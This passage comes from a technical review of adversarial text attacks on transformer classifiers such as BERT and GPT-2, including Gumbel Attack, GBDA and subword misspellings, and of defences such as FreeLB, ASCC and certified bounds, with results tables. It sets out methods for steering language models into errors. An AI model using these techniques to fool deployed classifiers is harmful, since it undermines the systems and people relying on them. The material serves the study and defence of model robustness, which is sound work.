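|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.92 | 0.08 | (0.84, 0.18) |
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.44 | (0.12, 0.07) |
| 10 | 0.51 | 0.49 | (0.01, 0.05) |

At a low temperature the model receives something close to a real token, but the gradient varies greatly from draw to draw. Raising the temperature steadies the gradient but moves the input towards an even blend of all the words. Jang and colleagues usually started at a high temperature and lowered it during training. *Beyond ReinMax* (2026) describes the same trade-off, with low temperatures giving low bias but high variance.

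### Learning where and what to replace

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Greedy Attack and Gumbel Attack*, used this technique to train networks that attack text classifiers. Their Gumbel Attack has two stages:

1. One network learns which positions in a text matter most. During training, it blends the embeddings at those positions with that of a blank padding token and learns which blends change the classifier's answer.
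2. A second network learns which word to put at each chosen position, using weighted averages of the embeddings of the 500 most frequent words.

Once trained, the networks rank the positions and words for any new text, and the attacker takes the top ones. This is fast because the attacker no longer has to search using the classifier. The companion method, Greedy Attack, tests each position and each replacement on the classifier. For a 300-word review and two replacements, that takes about 300 + 2 × 500 = 1,300 runs.

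Gumbel Attack was faster than Greedy Attack but weaker. On IMDB reviews, changing two words lowered a convolutional network's accuracy by 75% with Greedy Attack and by 25% with Gumbel Attack. On questions from Yahoo! Answers, Gumbel Attack also did worse than a method that picks positions by gradient size and replacements by matching signs, as Papernot and colleagues had done.

Neither Greedy Attack nor Gumbel Attack checks grammar or meaning. In one altered review, "the plot line interesting" became "the plot line script". People's accuracy fell by 10.5% on film reviews altered by Greedy Attack and by 7.5% on those altered by Gumbel Attack, so most of the changes did not mislead them.

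### GBDA: a separate distribution for each text

Guo and colleagues do not train an attacking network. Their Gradient-based Distributional Attack (GBDA) optimises a new distribution for every text it attacks. The distribution consists of a matrix Θ with one row for each of the text's n tokens and one column for each token in the vocabulary. The attack runs as follows:

1. Set every entry of Θ to 0, except the entry for the original token at each position, which starts at 12 or 15.
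2. Draw ten Gumbel-softmax samples and run the classifier and a language model on the averaged embeddings.
3. Compute the loss and adjust Θ by gradient. Repeat this and the previous step 100 times.
4. Draw a real text from the distribution and run the classifier on it. Stop when the classifier errs or after 100 draws.

With BERT's vocabulary of about 30,000 tokens, the starting values give the original token a probability of about 84% or 99%, so the search starts close to the original text. *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (2026), which uses a similar relaxation, notes that the slopes of the softmax are vanishingly small near a one-hot vector. Guo and colleagues use Adam, an optimiser that rescales gradients by their recent size, so small slopes can still move Θ.

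The loss has three terms:

L(Θ) = E[ℓ(e(π̃), y)] + λ₁ · NLL(π̃) + λ₂ · (1 − R(x, π̃)).

The first term makes the classifier err, the second keeps the text fluent, and the third keeps it similar to the original text x. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the last two.

**Making the classifier err.** The margin loss compares the classifier's raw score φ for the correct label y with the highest score for any other label:

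ℓ = max(φ(y) − max φ(k) + κ, 0), where k ranges over the wrong labels.

If the correct label scores 4, the best wrong label scores 1 and κ is 5, the loss is 8. The loss reaches zero once the wrong label leads by 5. From then on, this term has zero gradient, and the optimiser works only on fluency and similarity.

To keep the text fluent, Guo and colleagues use a causal language model, which predicts each token from the ones before it. For an ordinary text, the negative log-likelihood (NLL) is the sum of the negative logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives to each token. For a mixture of tokens, they average this quantity using the mixture's weights. If a position holds 70% of a token with a predicted probability of 10% and 30% of one with a probability of 1%, it contributes 0.7 × 2.3 + 0.3 × 4.6, or about 3.0. The tokens before that position are also mixtures, so the language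 model reads their averaged embeddings.

**Keeping the meaning.** BERTScore compares the vectors that a language model computes for tokens in context, so the same word can have different vectors in different sentences:

R(x, x′) = Σᵢ wᵢ maxⱼ vᵢ · v′ⱼ.

The similarity term matches each token i of the original with the most similar token j in the new text and sums these similarities, giving rarer tokens a larger weight wᵢ. A mixture can again replace the new text, so this term also has a gradient.

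A news story that begins "Turkey a step closer to Brussels" shows the effect of the fluency term. GBDA changed the classifier's prediction from World to Business both with and without the term. Without it, the altered text contained "Thecom Commission" and "accessrage negotiations". Adding the term made all the words real, but "The European Commission" became "The eurozone Union", and the accession talks were with Barcelona instead of Turkey.

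### Results on the attacked model

Guo and colleagues attacked 1,000 test texts per dataset on three transformers: BERT, GPT-2 and XLM, a model trained on English and German.

| Dataset | BERT before | BERT after | GPT-2 before | GPT-2 after | XLM before | XLM after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 95.1% | 2.5% | 94.8% | 6.6% | 94.4% | 5.4% |
| Yelp reviews | 97.3% | 4.7% | 97.8% | 2.9% | 96.3% | 3.4% |
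| IMDB | 93.0% | 3.0% | 93.8% | 7.6% | 87.6% | 0.1% |
| DBpedia | 99.2% | 7.1% | 99.2% | 5.2% | 99.1% | 7.6% |

On MNLI, accuracy under attack was between 1.3% and 13.5%. These figures count an attack as successful if any of up to 100 drawn texts fools the classifier. With 100 draws, a distribution in which only one text in 20 succeeds would be counted as successful more than 99% of the time, so the figures alone do not show how often a single draw succeeds. In a later comparison, *Character-level White-Box Adversarial Attacks against Transformers via Attachable Subwords Substitution* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2022) reports that GBDA needed an average of 5.8 queries per text on AG News, which suggests that a fair share of the draws succeed.

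In *TextGrad*, Hou, Jia and colleagues (2022) tested GBDA on BERT and found that it succeeded on 70.3% of AG News texts, whereas the figures from Guo and colleagues correspond to about 97%. Hou and colleagues set the similarity weight to 200, the top of Guo and colleagues' range, because smaller values gave very poor texts on this dataset. The success rate therefore probably depends heavily on how much damage to the text the attacker accepts.

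The two groups also differ on GBDA's speed. Guo and colleagues report that it takes 20 seconds per text, about the same as BERT-Attack, a black-box method that replaces words with others that BERT predicts in the same context. Hou and colleagues measured 11.4 seconds for GBDA and 1.7 for BERT-Attack on short film-review sentences.

### Drawing texts for another model

An attacker can draw any number of different texts from an optimised distribution and try them on a model whose weights are unavailable. Guo and colleagues optimised distributions on GPT-2 and drew up to 1,000 texts from each to attack BERT classifiers. This attack requires only the label BERT chooses, whereas BERT-Attack also requires the probabilities.

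| Dataset | Attack | Accuracy under attack | Queries per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | GBDA | 8.8% | 107 |
| AG News | BERT-Attack | 10.6% | 213 |
| Yelp reviews | GBDA | 2.6% | 43 |
| Yelp reviews | BERT-Attack | 5.1% | 273 |
| IMDB | GBDA | 8.5% | 116 |
| IMDB | BERT-Attack | 11.4% | 454 |

The query counts exclude the computation used to optimise on GPT-2. On MNLI, BERT-Attack needed fewer queries than GBDA but changed the meaning more, according to an automatic similarity score. The same GPT-2 distributions reduced the accuracy of three other transformers on IMDB, to 13.1% for ALBERT, 17.4% for RoBERTa and 12.1% for XLNet.

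A weaker similarity penalty made the attack transfer better but also changed the text more. On AG News, the similarity score was 0.82 when Guo and colleagues attacked BERT directly and 0.69 when they transferred the attack from GPT-2.

### Do the altered texts keep their labels?

Guo and colleagues used automatic scores to judge the meaning of their texts, but some of their examples suggest that these scores miss important changes. In one MNLI pair, the first sentence requires pesticide concentrations to stay below official limits where such limits exist. The second sentence originally stated that there is "no assigned value" for the maximum concentration, which contradicts the first. GBDA changed "no" to "varying", and the classifier then labelled the second sentence as following from the first. That label is reasonable for the new sentence, so this attack may not have exposed an error.

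In another pair, GBDA changed "You're a living desert camel" to "You're a living desert animal". "Animal" is broader than "camel", so a sentence that rules out a camel doesn't necessarily rule out an animal. The correct label may have changed here too, and the classifier gave its new answer with only 51% confidence.

Hou and colleagues developed TextGrad, an attack that optimises token probabilities and penalises a loss of fluency. They asked four annotators to label 100 successful attacks on film-review sentences as positive or negative. The annotators' labels matched the original ones only 43.5% of the time, although random guessing would match about half. TextGrad excludes antonyms and limits how many words it changes, but these precautions were not enough to preserve the sentiment.

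### Limits of the matrix

GBDA can only replace tokens, because the matrix has a fixed number of rows. Guo and colleagues note that inserting or deleting tokens would not be a simple extension, and that the texts may be less natural without these edits.

The matrix is also much larger than the attack needs. For a 50-token text and a vocabulary of 30,000, it has 1.5 million adjustable numbers, though most attacks change only a few tokens. The fluency term also requires a language model with the same vocabulary as the classifier. Guo and colleagues had to train a new one for BERT, and Hou and colleagues could not run GBDA on RoBERTa or ALBERT because the published code included no suitable language model.

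Drawn tokens can also change when they are turned into text and tokenised again. GBDA may draw "jui" and "cy", which spell "juicy", but the classifier's tokeniser splits that word into "juic" and "y". About 2% of tokens change this way. Guo and colleagues measured all their accuracy figures on the re-tokenised text, so the results already include any failures this causes.

### When the mixture works but the text does not

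A relaxation such as GBDA can only produce weighted averages of the word embeddings, with weights that are at least 0 and add up to 1. The set of all such averages is called the convex hull of the embeddings. In the toy vocabulary, the hull is a four-sided figure with a word at each corner, and the mixture (0.4, 0.11) lies inside it. An unconstrained embedding perturbation can leave the hull. For example, the fast gradient step moved "good" to (0.76, 0.38), which lies outside, so no mixture of the four words can reproduce it.

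Staying inside the hull does not guarantee that a real text will fool the classifier. Suppose the classifier errs only when the first coordinate is between 0.2 and 0.5. The mixture of "good" and "awful" has a first coordinate of 0.4, so it fools the classifier. But "good" is at 1.0 and "awful" is at −1.0, so neither word fools it when drawn from the mixture. In general, a network's loss on an average of embeddings differs from its average loss on the separate words.

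Drawing the token at each position independently causes a further mismatch. If the distribution gives equal weight to "New" and "Los" at one position and to "York" and "Angeles" at the next, half of the draws are "New Angeles" or "Los York", and an attack that needs one of the real names fails on those draws.

GBDA reduces the gap by optimising on noisy samples, which at low temperatures lie close to real tokens. TextGrad draws actual tokens during optimisation and averages the gradients over 20 draws. When Hou and colleagues removed this sampling, TextGrad's success rate fell from 68.9% to 54.2% on AG News and from 90.3% to 78.3% on film-review sentences. (Both versions ran without restarts from new starting points.)

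The gap also appears when a classifier has been trained to handle mixtures. Hou and colleagues attacked a BERT model trained with ASCC, a defence that uses weighted averages of word embeddings. GBDA succeeded on 27.7% of film-review sentences, while TextFooler, a black-box attack that substitutes real words, succeeded on 83.5%. The defence probably made the classifier stable on the mixtures that guide GBDA without making it equally stable on real texts.

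Song, Rush and Shmatikov (2020), in *Adversarial Semantic Collisions*, had already combined a relaxation with a search over real words to generate texts that are unrelated to a given query but that a model judges similar to it in meaning. Their method first optimises a softmax mixture at each position, without Gumbel noise. It then works from left to right, testing the most probable words on the model and leaving later positions as mixtures until it reaches them. Simply taking the most probable word at every position "discards information from nearby words" and gave worse results. Once the text is complete, the method turns it back into a mixture and repeats the process. Inserting such texts into irrelevant documents moved the documents' median rank in a search system from 1,000 to around 10.

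In *Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent*, Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2024) point out that Gumbel-softmax does not push the learned distribution towards a single token. They also found GBDA much weaker against chat models than their own relaxation.

### Misspellings made from subwords

Liu and colleagues tackled the gap by adding a second loss to GBDA's approach. One loss uses the Gumbel-softmax mixture, and the other uses only its most probable token:

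ℓ = ℓ(e(π), y) + λ · ℓ(e(π̂), y),

where π̂ is the one-hot vector for that token. The model reads the real token, but the gradient flows back through the mixture. Jang and colleagues had proposed a similar device for problems that require discrete values, the straight-through Gumbel estimator, which adapts an older straight-through method to Gumbel-softmax.

The attack misspells words by replacing pieces of them. It uses the gradient to find the words that matter most, then splits each into at least three pieces and optimises the middle ones. To keep the misspellings readable, Liu and colleagues rendered every piece in Helvetica, used an image-recognition network to convert the images to vectors, and penalised replacements that looked different. Another penalty keeps the length similar. In one business story, the attack changed "economy" to "econ0my", and BERT classified the story as science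 and technology.

The subword attack reduced BERT's accuracy on AG News from 95.1% to 3.2%, while GBDA reduced it to 3.5%. The average edit distance, which counts character changes, was 17.3 per text for the subword attack and 76.3 for GBDA. People classified 90.3% of the original texts correctly and 80.8% of the altered ones. They noticed most of the misspellings but could correct most of them.

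Changing pieces of words makes the tokeniser more likely to split the altered text differently. This happened to 31.2% of the words, but it caused only about a third of the failed attacks. In most of the other failures, the optimisation had not found a good enough replacement.

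## Did training on embedding perturbations protect models against real text attacks?

Training on embedding perturbations gave models partial protection against attacks that change real words or characters. The protection was weak when researchers chose small perturbations for accuracy, and considerably stronger when they allowed larger ones. Even the best of these models failed on about half the texts under some attacks, and most tests did not use the strongest possible attacks.

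### Training on noise, testing on flips

Ebrahimi and colleagues trained their character-level news classifier in four ways and attacked each version with HotFlip on the full AG News test set. For embedding perturbations, they adapted Miyato and colleagues' method to character embeddings.

| Training | Error on clean stories | HotFlip's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8.27% | 98.16% |
| Random character changes | 8.60% | 95.63% |
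| Embedding perturbations | 8.03% | 87.43% |
| HotFlip's own flips | 7.65% | 69.32% |

Training on embedding perturbations lowered the attack's success rate by about 11 points, compared with about 29 for training on real character flips and less than 3 for training on random character changes. Although the embedding perturbations match no real character, they follow the gradient, and they protected the classifier better than random changes that someone could type.

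The test favours training on flips, because the attack also used flips and chose them with the same gradient estimate. The classifier trained on embedding perturbations had never seen flips in training. Ebrahimi and colleagues left insertions and deletions out of both the training and the test because they take longer to generate. The results show that it helps to train on the kind of edit the attacker makes, but not how the two methods would compare against an attack that neither classifier was trained on.

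The test was hard on both methods because the attack used beam search, whereas HotFlip took all its flips from a single gradient calculation during training. Ebrahimi and colleagues attribute the attack's remaining 69% success rate to this difference.

### Is an embedding adversary "strictly stronger"?

In the FreeLB paper, Zhu and colleagues argue that their adversary is "strictly stronger than a more conventional text-based adversary" because it can make changes that are impossible in text. This is correct if the perturbation has no norm bound. Replacing token a with token b adds v(b) − v(a) to one embedding, so an adversary that can add any vector can reproduce every substitution and also reach points between word embeddings.

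But Zhu and colleagues also keep the perturbation small in order to preserve the meaning. With a norm bound, the embedding adversary can copy a substitution only if

‖v(b) − v(a)‖ ≤ ε.

In the toy vocabulary, no other word lies within a bound of 0.3 around "good". The text attacker can then replace "good" with another word, which the embedding adversary cannot do, and neither attacker is strictly stronger.

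Several substitutions need an even larger bound, because the bound applies to the whole text. Replacing k words, each with one at distance d, produces a total perturbation of length d√k. The largest bound that Zhu and colleagues list for GLUE is 0.6, so ten such substitutions would fit only if each new word were at most 0.19 from the old one. They do not report how far apart synonyms lie in their models' embedding spaces, so it is unclear how many substitutions their bounds contained.

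A wide bound is also not enough if training never finds the harmful points inside it. For CoLA, the grammar task, Zhu and colleagues set the bound ε to 0.2 but took only three steps of length 0.025, so the search moved at most 0.075 from its random starting point.

None of this undermines FreeLB's results, because the method was meant to raise ordinary accuracy. Zhu and colleagues did not attack their models with altered text. Other researchers often assumed that training on perturbed embeddings would fail as a defence. Wang and Wang (2020) write in *Defense of Word-level Adversarial Attacks via Random Substitution Encoding* that models trained this way "could not resist word-level adversarial attacks". Their experiments did not test this, because their adversarial training baseline used texts with real substitutions.

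### Eleven defences against three attacks

In *Searching for an Effective Defender*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2021) trained BERT with eleven defences and tested each model against the black-box attacks TextFooler, TextBugger and BERT-Attack. Some defences train on a list of synonyms. Earlier tests had often given them the attacker's own list, but Li and colleagues built separate lists for attackers and defenders.

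One of the eleven was FreeLB++, their own variant of FreeLB. It drops the norm bound and takes 30 steps on AG News and 10 on IMDB, compared with the two or three that Zhu and colleagues used. The perturbation still has a maximum length, because t steps of length α can move it by at most tα.

The table gives ordinary accuracy and accuracy under attack for some of the defences. Data augmentation adds successful adversarial texts to the training data, and RanMASK hides random words and averages the predictions on the resulting texts.

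| Defence | AG News, clean | TextFooler | BERT-Attack | IMDB, clean | TextFooler | BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.5% | 19.1% | 27.2% | 92.1% | 10.3% | 5.8% |
| Data augmentation | 94.4% | 38.6% | 42.9% | 91.9% | 19.0% | 7.4% |
| RanMASK | 91.7% | 37.9% | 49.5% | 92.3% | 22.0% | 36.0% |
| FreeLB | 94.7% | 31.6% | 43.9% | 93.0% | 29.4% | 21.7% |
| FreeLB++ | 95.1% | 51.5% | 41.8% | 93.2% | 45.3% | 39.9% |

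Ordinary FreeLB helped against all these attacks, so training on embedding perturbations does give some protection. FreeLB++ did much better under TextFooler and was at least as accurate as any other defence on clean text. It had the highest accuracy under TextBugger too, at 55.9% on AG News and 42.9% on IMDB.

Under BERT-Attack on AG News, however, FreeLB++ scored 2.1 points lower than FreeLB. That gap could be due to chance in a test of 1,000 stories, but there was clearly no gain like the one under TextFooler. One reason may be that BERT-Attack substitutes words that BERT predicts in context, which could lie further from the original word than the neighbours TextFooler picks from a fixed embedding space. This cannot be the whole explanation, because FreeLB++ nearly doubled accuracy under BERT-Attack on IMDB.

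Li and colleagues also varied the norm bound for FreeLB and for training with projected gradient descent (PGD):

| Training | ε | Clean | TextFooler | BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.01 | 94.9% | 21.8% | 31.5% |
| PGD | 0.1 | 95.3% | 43.6% | 45.1% |
| PGD | 1 or none | 95.2% | 45.2% | 45.3% |
| FreeLB | 0.01 | 95.4% | 30.5% | 43.6% |
| FreeLB | 0.1 | 95.5% | 36.1% | 40.0% |
| FreeLB | 1 or none | 94.9% | 45.8% | 42.5% |

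A bound of 1 gives the same results as no bound because the steps never reach that far. Under TextFooler, widening the bound helped both methods, as one would expect if a narrow bound leaves out most substitutions. Li and colleagues did not measure whether the substitutes lay inside the wider region, so this explanation is unproven. They write that clean accuracy also rises as the bound widens, but FreeLB's fell at the widest setting.

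The comparison probably makes ordinary FreeLB look weaker than it was. Li and colleagues describe 0.01 as a usual value for the bound ε, citing Zhu and colleagues. But Zhu and colleagues used 0.01 on only one GLUE task, and their bounds for the other eight were at least fifteen times as wide. In the main comparison, FreeLB scored 31.6% under TextFooler, close to the 30.5% it scored with the narrowest bound.

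FreeLB++ had its highest clean accuracy with five steps and its highest accuracy under attack with 30, and each declined with more steps. Li and colleagues suggest that the perturbed embeddings eventually become too unlike the original texts to be useful for training. Training with 30 steps also takes a lot of computation.

### Regions that fit the synonyms

A norm bound allows perturbations in every direction, including directions with no synonyms. If the defender knows which words an attacker may substitute, they can concentrate training on the region around those words.

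Suppose the toy vocabulary also contains "great" at (1.3, 0.1), and an attacker may replace "good" with "fine" or "great". A circle centered on "good" needs a radius of 0.58 to include both words, so its area is about 1.07. The smallest upright rectangle around the three words has an area of 0.30. Their convex hull, the triangle with a word at each corner, has an area of 0.09. Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, and the differences in volume can be far greater.

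Dong, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions*, train on the hull. Their method, Adversarial Sparse Convex Combination (ASCC), represents each perturbed embedding as a weighted average of the embeddings of a word and its synonyms, with softmax weights wⱼ. A gradient search adjusts the weights to maximise

loss − α · H(w), where H(w) = −Σ wⱼ log wⱼ.

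H, the entropy of the weights, is 0.69 for an equal mixture of two words, 0.33 for a 90–10 mixture and zero for a single word, so the penalty pushes the search towards real substitutions. For a convolutional network (CNN) on IMDB, adding the penalty raised accuracy under PWWS, a greedy synonym attack, from 61.6% to 75.7%. Training on unrestricted mixtures had evidently left the model vulnerable to some substitutions of real words.

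Dong and colleagues compared the regions under a genetic attack, which keeps a population of altered texts and repeatedly changes and combines them. In the table's second row, each word has its own norm bound. In the third, training uses the synonyms that HotFlip's estimate ranks highest.

| Training on IMDB | LSTM, clean | LSTM, attacked | CNN, clean | CNN, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.5% | 1.0% | 87.2% | 7.0% |
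| Norm bound | 84.6% | 20.1% | 84.5% | 36.7% |
| HotFlip's choice of synonyms | 83.2% | 72.5% | 80.3% | 51.2% |
| Rectangular box | 76.8% | 64.7% | 81.0% | 75.0% |
| Convex hull (ASCC) | 82.5% | 79.0% | 81.7% | 78.2% |

Training with the norm bound ranked last among the defences on both networks. Its perturbation region had a less suitable shape, and it also lacked the attacker's synonym list, which the other three methods used in training. It lowered clean accuracy in Dong and colleagues' experiments, whereas Miyato and colleagues had found a gain. Dong and colleagues chose every method's settings for accuracy under attack, which supports the view that the earlier gains depended on choosing ε for clean accuracy.

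Much of ASCC's protection comes from its embeddings. Dong and colleagues took the embeddings from an ASCC model, froze them and trained a new LSTM on top in the ordinary way. Its accuracy under the genetic attack was 73.4%, compared with 7.9% for an LSTM with frozen GloVe embeddings. The full method reduced clean accuracy more with BERT, from 92.2% to 77.5%, while raising accuracy under attack from 16.4% to 70.2%.

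*Defense against Adversarial Attacks in NLP via Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) also uses the convex hull, but starts from random points in it. Its method, DNE, draws the weights for each point from a Dirichlet distribution, which makes them add up to 1, and then takes gradient steps towards higher loss. At test time, DNE draws several versions of each text and combines the predictions.

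DNE widens the hull during training to include synonyms of synonyms, because an attacker may already have replaced "good" with "fine" before the model sees the text, and the model then samples around "fine" instead of "good". When Zhou and colleagues left out the synonyms of synonyms, accuracy under the genetic attack on IMDB fell from 75.4% to 30.4%. Leaving out the gradient search lowered it to 40.8%. With an LSTM, the full method scored 77.2% under attack, while replacing words with random synonyms in training and testing scored 8.1%.

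### Certified bounds

ASCC and DNE search for harmful points and can miss some. A certified defence instead proves that no allowed substitution changes the model's answer on a given text. Long texts have too many allowed versions to check each one, and the median IMDB review has 10³¹ (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, 2019).

They use interval bound propagation, which replaces each number in the network with a range. For each coordinate of an embedding, the range runs from the smallest to the largest value among the allowed words:

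lower = min v(w)ⱼ, upper = max v(w)ⱼ, taken over all allowed words w.

Each layer then converts the ranges of its inputs into ranges for its outputs. If the correct label's lowest possible score is above every other label's highest possible score, the model is guaranteed to classify every version correctly.

In the toy example, the ranges are 0.7 to 1.3 for the first coordinate and −0.3 to 0.2 for the second. Suppose a classifier computes the score 0.8x₁ − 0.6x₂ and answers "positive" if it is above 0.5. The lower bound combines the smallest x₁ with the largest x₂:

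0.8 × 0.7 − 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.44.

The actual scores are 0.68 for "good", 0.74 for "fine" and 0.98 for "great", so the model classifies all three as positive. The bound fails to certify this because it includes the corner (0.7, 0.2), which is not the embedding of any word.

To tighten the bounds, Jia and colleagues trained the network to lower both its ordinary loss and the upper bound on its worst-case loss. The network also learned to transform the word embeddings so that a box fit more tightly around the synonyms. Their best model, a CNN, was provably correct on all allowed versions of 74.2% of IMDB test reviews. Its accuracy under the genetic attack was 75.0%, so its accuracy under the worst allowed substitutions lies between those two figures. Clean accuracy fell from 89% to 81%. A model trained on randomly substituted texts reached 41% under the attack, according to the published version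 of the paper.

Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, make the first layer's bounds tighter by evaluating that layer on the actual substitutions. In the toy example this gives a lower bound of 0.68, and the certificate succeeds. To cover several substitutions without listing every combination, they stretch each single change by the number allowed. With two changes d₁ and d₂ to a text x, for instance,

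x + d₁ + d₂ = ½(x + 2d₁) + ½(x + 2d₂),

so the text with both changes lies halfway between the two stretched points and therefore inside their convex hull.

After the first layer, the method uses ordinary intervals, which become looser with each layer. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports that the intervals are too loose to use with BERT. The paper's own method certified 76.45% of IMDB reviews. *SAFER* (2020) avoids intervals by replacing words with random synonyms many times and measuring how often the classifier gives each label. It then computes q, the most that any allowed substitution could change these shares, and certifies the text if the correct label leads by at least 2q.

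### When the attacker uses other synonyms

A robustness certificate covers only the word substitutions on its list. Jia and colleagues allow up to eight neighbours per word, taken from an embedding space that keeps antonyms apart.

Li and colleagues measured how much three defences depend on knowing the attacker's list. The table shows accuracy under TextFooler on AG News.

| Defence | Attacker's list | Separate list |
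|---|---|---|
| SAFER | 46.6% | 31.8% |
| DNE | 44.9% | 28.7% |
| ASCC | 39.0% | 28.2% |

The separate lists still overlapped considerably, so a completely different list might lower accuracy further. Without the attacker's list, the three methods did no better than ordinary FreeLB, which uses no synonyms and scored 31.6%. On IMDB, however, SAFER still clearly outperformed FreeLB under TextFooler, scoring 39.5% compared with 29.4%.

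Li and colleagues consider access to the attacker's synonym list unrealistic because a defender cannot decide which synonyms an attacker will use. Without that list, a broad region defined without synonyms can be more useful than a tight one around the wrong words. Norm-bounded training, or FreeLB++ without a bound, therefore has a practical advantage that earlier comparisons obscured.

### What a limited attack can measure

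Accuracy under attack is only an upper limit on a model's true robustness, because an attack can miss harmful texts that exist. A weak attack can put that limit far too high.

Huang and colleagues measured the error by trying every allowed change to short film-review sentences. An attacker could make up to three typos, each replacing a letter with one next to it on the keyboard, which gives up to 1.4 million versions of a sentence.

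| Training | Clean | HotFlip | Every allowed change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.8% | 36.5% | 10.3% |
| Random typing errors | 79.8% | 37.8% | 13.7% |
| HotFlip's changes | 79.0% | 74.9% | 25.8% |
| Interval bounds | 74.2% | 73.1% | 73.1% |

Training on HotFlip's changes seemed to make the classifier almost immune to attack, but about two thirds of this apparent robustness disappeared under a full search of the allowed changes. In one case, HotFlip failed to change the classifier's answer, but replacing "seen" with "sern" changed it. With synonym substitutions, the accuracy of a classifier trained the same way fell only from 76.8% under HotFlip to 74.6% under the full search, probably because each sentence had at most 5,136 versions to search.

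A stronger attack can also change which defence looks best. When Zhou and colleagues tested BERT on SNLI, accuracy under the PWWS attack was 72.7% with random synonym replacement and 71.7% with DNE. Under the genetic attack, accuracy fell to 27.0% with random replacement and 61.6% with DNE.

Li and colleagues let an attacker change at most 30% of the words in a news story or 10% in a film review, and required the altered text to stay similar to the original according to an automatic score. They also limited the attacker to 50 queries to the model per word, or about 2,200 for an average news story. Genetic attacks performed poorly under this query limit, so they left them out. The limits on wording help to exclude texts whose meaning has changed, but the query limit only makes the attacks easier to withstand.

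Query-based attacks can miss many adversarial examples, as the results for SAFER show. With the same underlying classifier, SAFER's accuracy under TextFooler was 31.8% when it reported the average score over many random versions of a text, and 78.6% when it reported the share of versions that voted for each label. TextFooler looks for words that lower the score slightly. When nearly all the votes agree, replacing one word often leaves the shares unchanged, so the attack stops. Li and colleagues therefore recommend averaging scores when comparing defences.

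The figures for FreeLB++ also need caution. Li and colleagues did not test it against a gradient-based attack such as GBDA, which left an undefended BERT with far lower accuracy on AG News than TextFooler did. The improvement from 19.1% to 51.5% is good evidence that training with larger embedding perturbations makes TextFooler less effective, but it does not establish that half of the stories are safe from every similar substitution.

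## Why were embedding perturbations seen as unrealistic for text?

Researchers saw embedding perturbations as unrealistic because an attacker who can only type cannot submit a perturbed embedding, and because nobody can read one to check what it means. The first objection does not apply when anyone can download the model's weights. The second still applies to classifiers, but it matters much less when the attacker wants a harmful answer instead of a wrong label.

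### No word and no access

Miyato and colleagues offered their method only as a way to train better classifiers, because a perturbed embedding does not map to any word and "the adversary presumably does not ...".

The argument needs both premises, that the perturbed vector matches no word and that the attacker can't write to the embedding layer. An attacker could type the word if every vector had one, and could insert the vector directly with access to the embedding layer. The first premise holds for any model with a fixed vocabulary, because text is discrete. The second depends on how the owner runs the model, and the word "presumably" marks it as an assumption.

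Seeing embedding perturbations as unrealistic was sensible for the classifiers of the time. A company that filters comments on its own servers receives only strings from outsiders and looks up the embeddings itself. An intruder who could overwrite those embeddings could probably overwrite the predicted label too, which would be much simpler than computing a perturbation.

### Examples that nobody can read

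Ebrahimi and colleagues called perturbed embeddings "pseudo-adversarial examples" and noted that Miyato and colleagues had produced no real adversarial text. Real text is more practical because a researcher can show it to crowd workers, try it on another model, or read it to see what kind of mistake the classifier makes.

No one could type perturbed embeddings as text, but this is a weaker argument against training on them than against using them as attacks. Training on them made one character-level classifier somewhat harder to attack.

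The distance between a perturbed vector and the nearest vector that typed text could produce also depends on the model. A character-level model computes a separate vector for each misspelling, so its word representations fill the space more densely than those of a word-level model. Ebrahimi and colleagues suggest that this density makes character-level models more likely to fail under small perturbations. An attacker can reach some of the points between real words by misspelling a word, at least in the layers that combine characters into words.

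### Opposites lie close together

A norm bound keeps a perturbed embedding close in meaning to the original only if nearby embeddings have similar meanings, and often they don't. "Good" and "bad" were near neighbours in the film-review classifier of Miyato and colleagues. *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints* (Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues, 2016) attributes the problem to the usual way of training embeddings, which gives similar vectors to words that appear in similar contexts. "East" and "west" appear in nearly identical contexts, so their vectors are similar.

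In GloVe, the nearest neighbours of "expensive" were, in order, "pricey", "cheaper", "costly", "overpriced" and "inexpensive". A region around "expensive" wide enough to include "costly" would therefore also include "cheaper".

Mrkšić and colleagues developed a repair called counter-fitting. It measures the distance d between two vectors as 1 minus their cosine similarity and adjusts the vectors to minimise the sum of three penalties:

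- For each pair of antonyms, max(0, 1 − d), which pushes the two vectors apart until they are perpendicular.
- For each pair of synonyms, d, which pulls the two vectors together.
- For each pair of words that were close originally, max(0, d′ − d), where d′ is the new distance. This resists moving old neighbours apart.

In the classifier that Miyato and colleagues trained without perturbations, the distance between "good" and "bad" was 0.361. A pair of antonyms at that distance would add 0.639 to the first penalty.

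Mrkšić and colleagues counter-fitted word embeddings using 12,802 antonym pairs and 31,828 synonym pairs from existing word databases. Afterwards, the nearest neighbours of "expensive" were "costly", "pricy", "overpriced", "pricey" and "afford". The rank correlation between GloVe similarities and human ratings rose from 0.41 to 0.58, compared with an average of 0.78 for individual annotators. In a second set of embeddings, counter-fitting corrected the similarity of "sunset" and "sunrise" but not that of "groom" and "bride".

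TextFooler and other word-substitution attacks later chose their replacements from counter-fitted embeddings. This does not improve a norm bound unless the model itself uses those embeddings. *A Hybrid Protocol for Large-Scale Semantic Dataset Generation in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) still describes confusing synonyms with antonyms as a core difficulty, and notes that counter-fitting depends on ready-made word lists.

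Adversarial training can reduce the problem by moving such words apart. In the experiment by Miyato and colleagues, it increased the distance between "good" and "bad" from 0.361 to 0.463. The objection therefore applies more strongly to perturbations used to attack a finished model, whose embeddings are fixed.

### Does the label survive?

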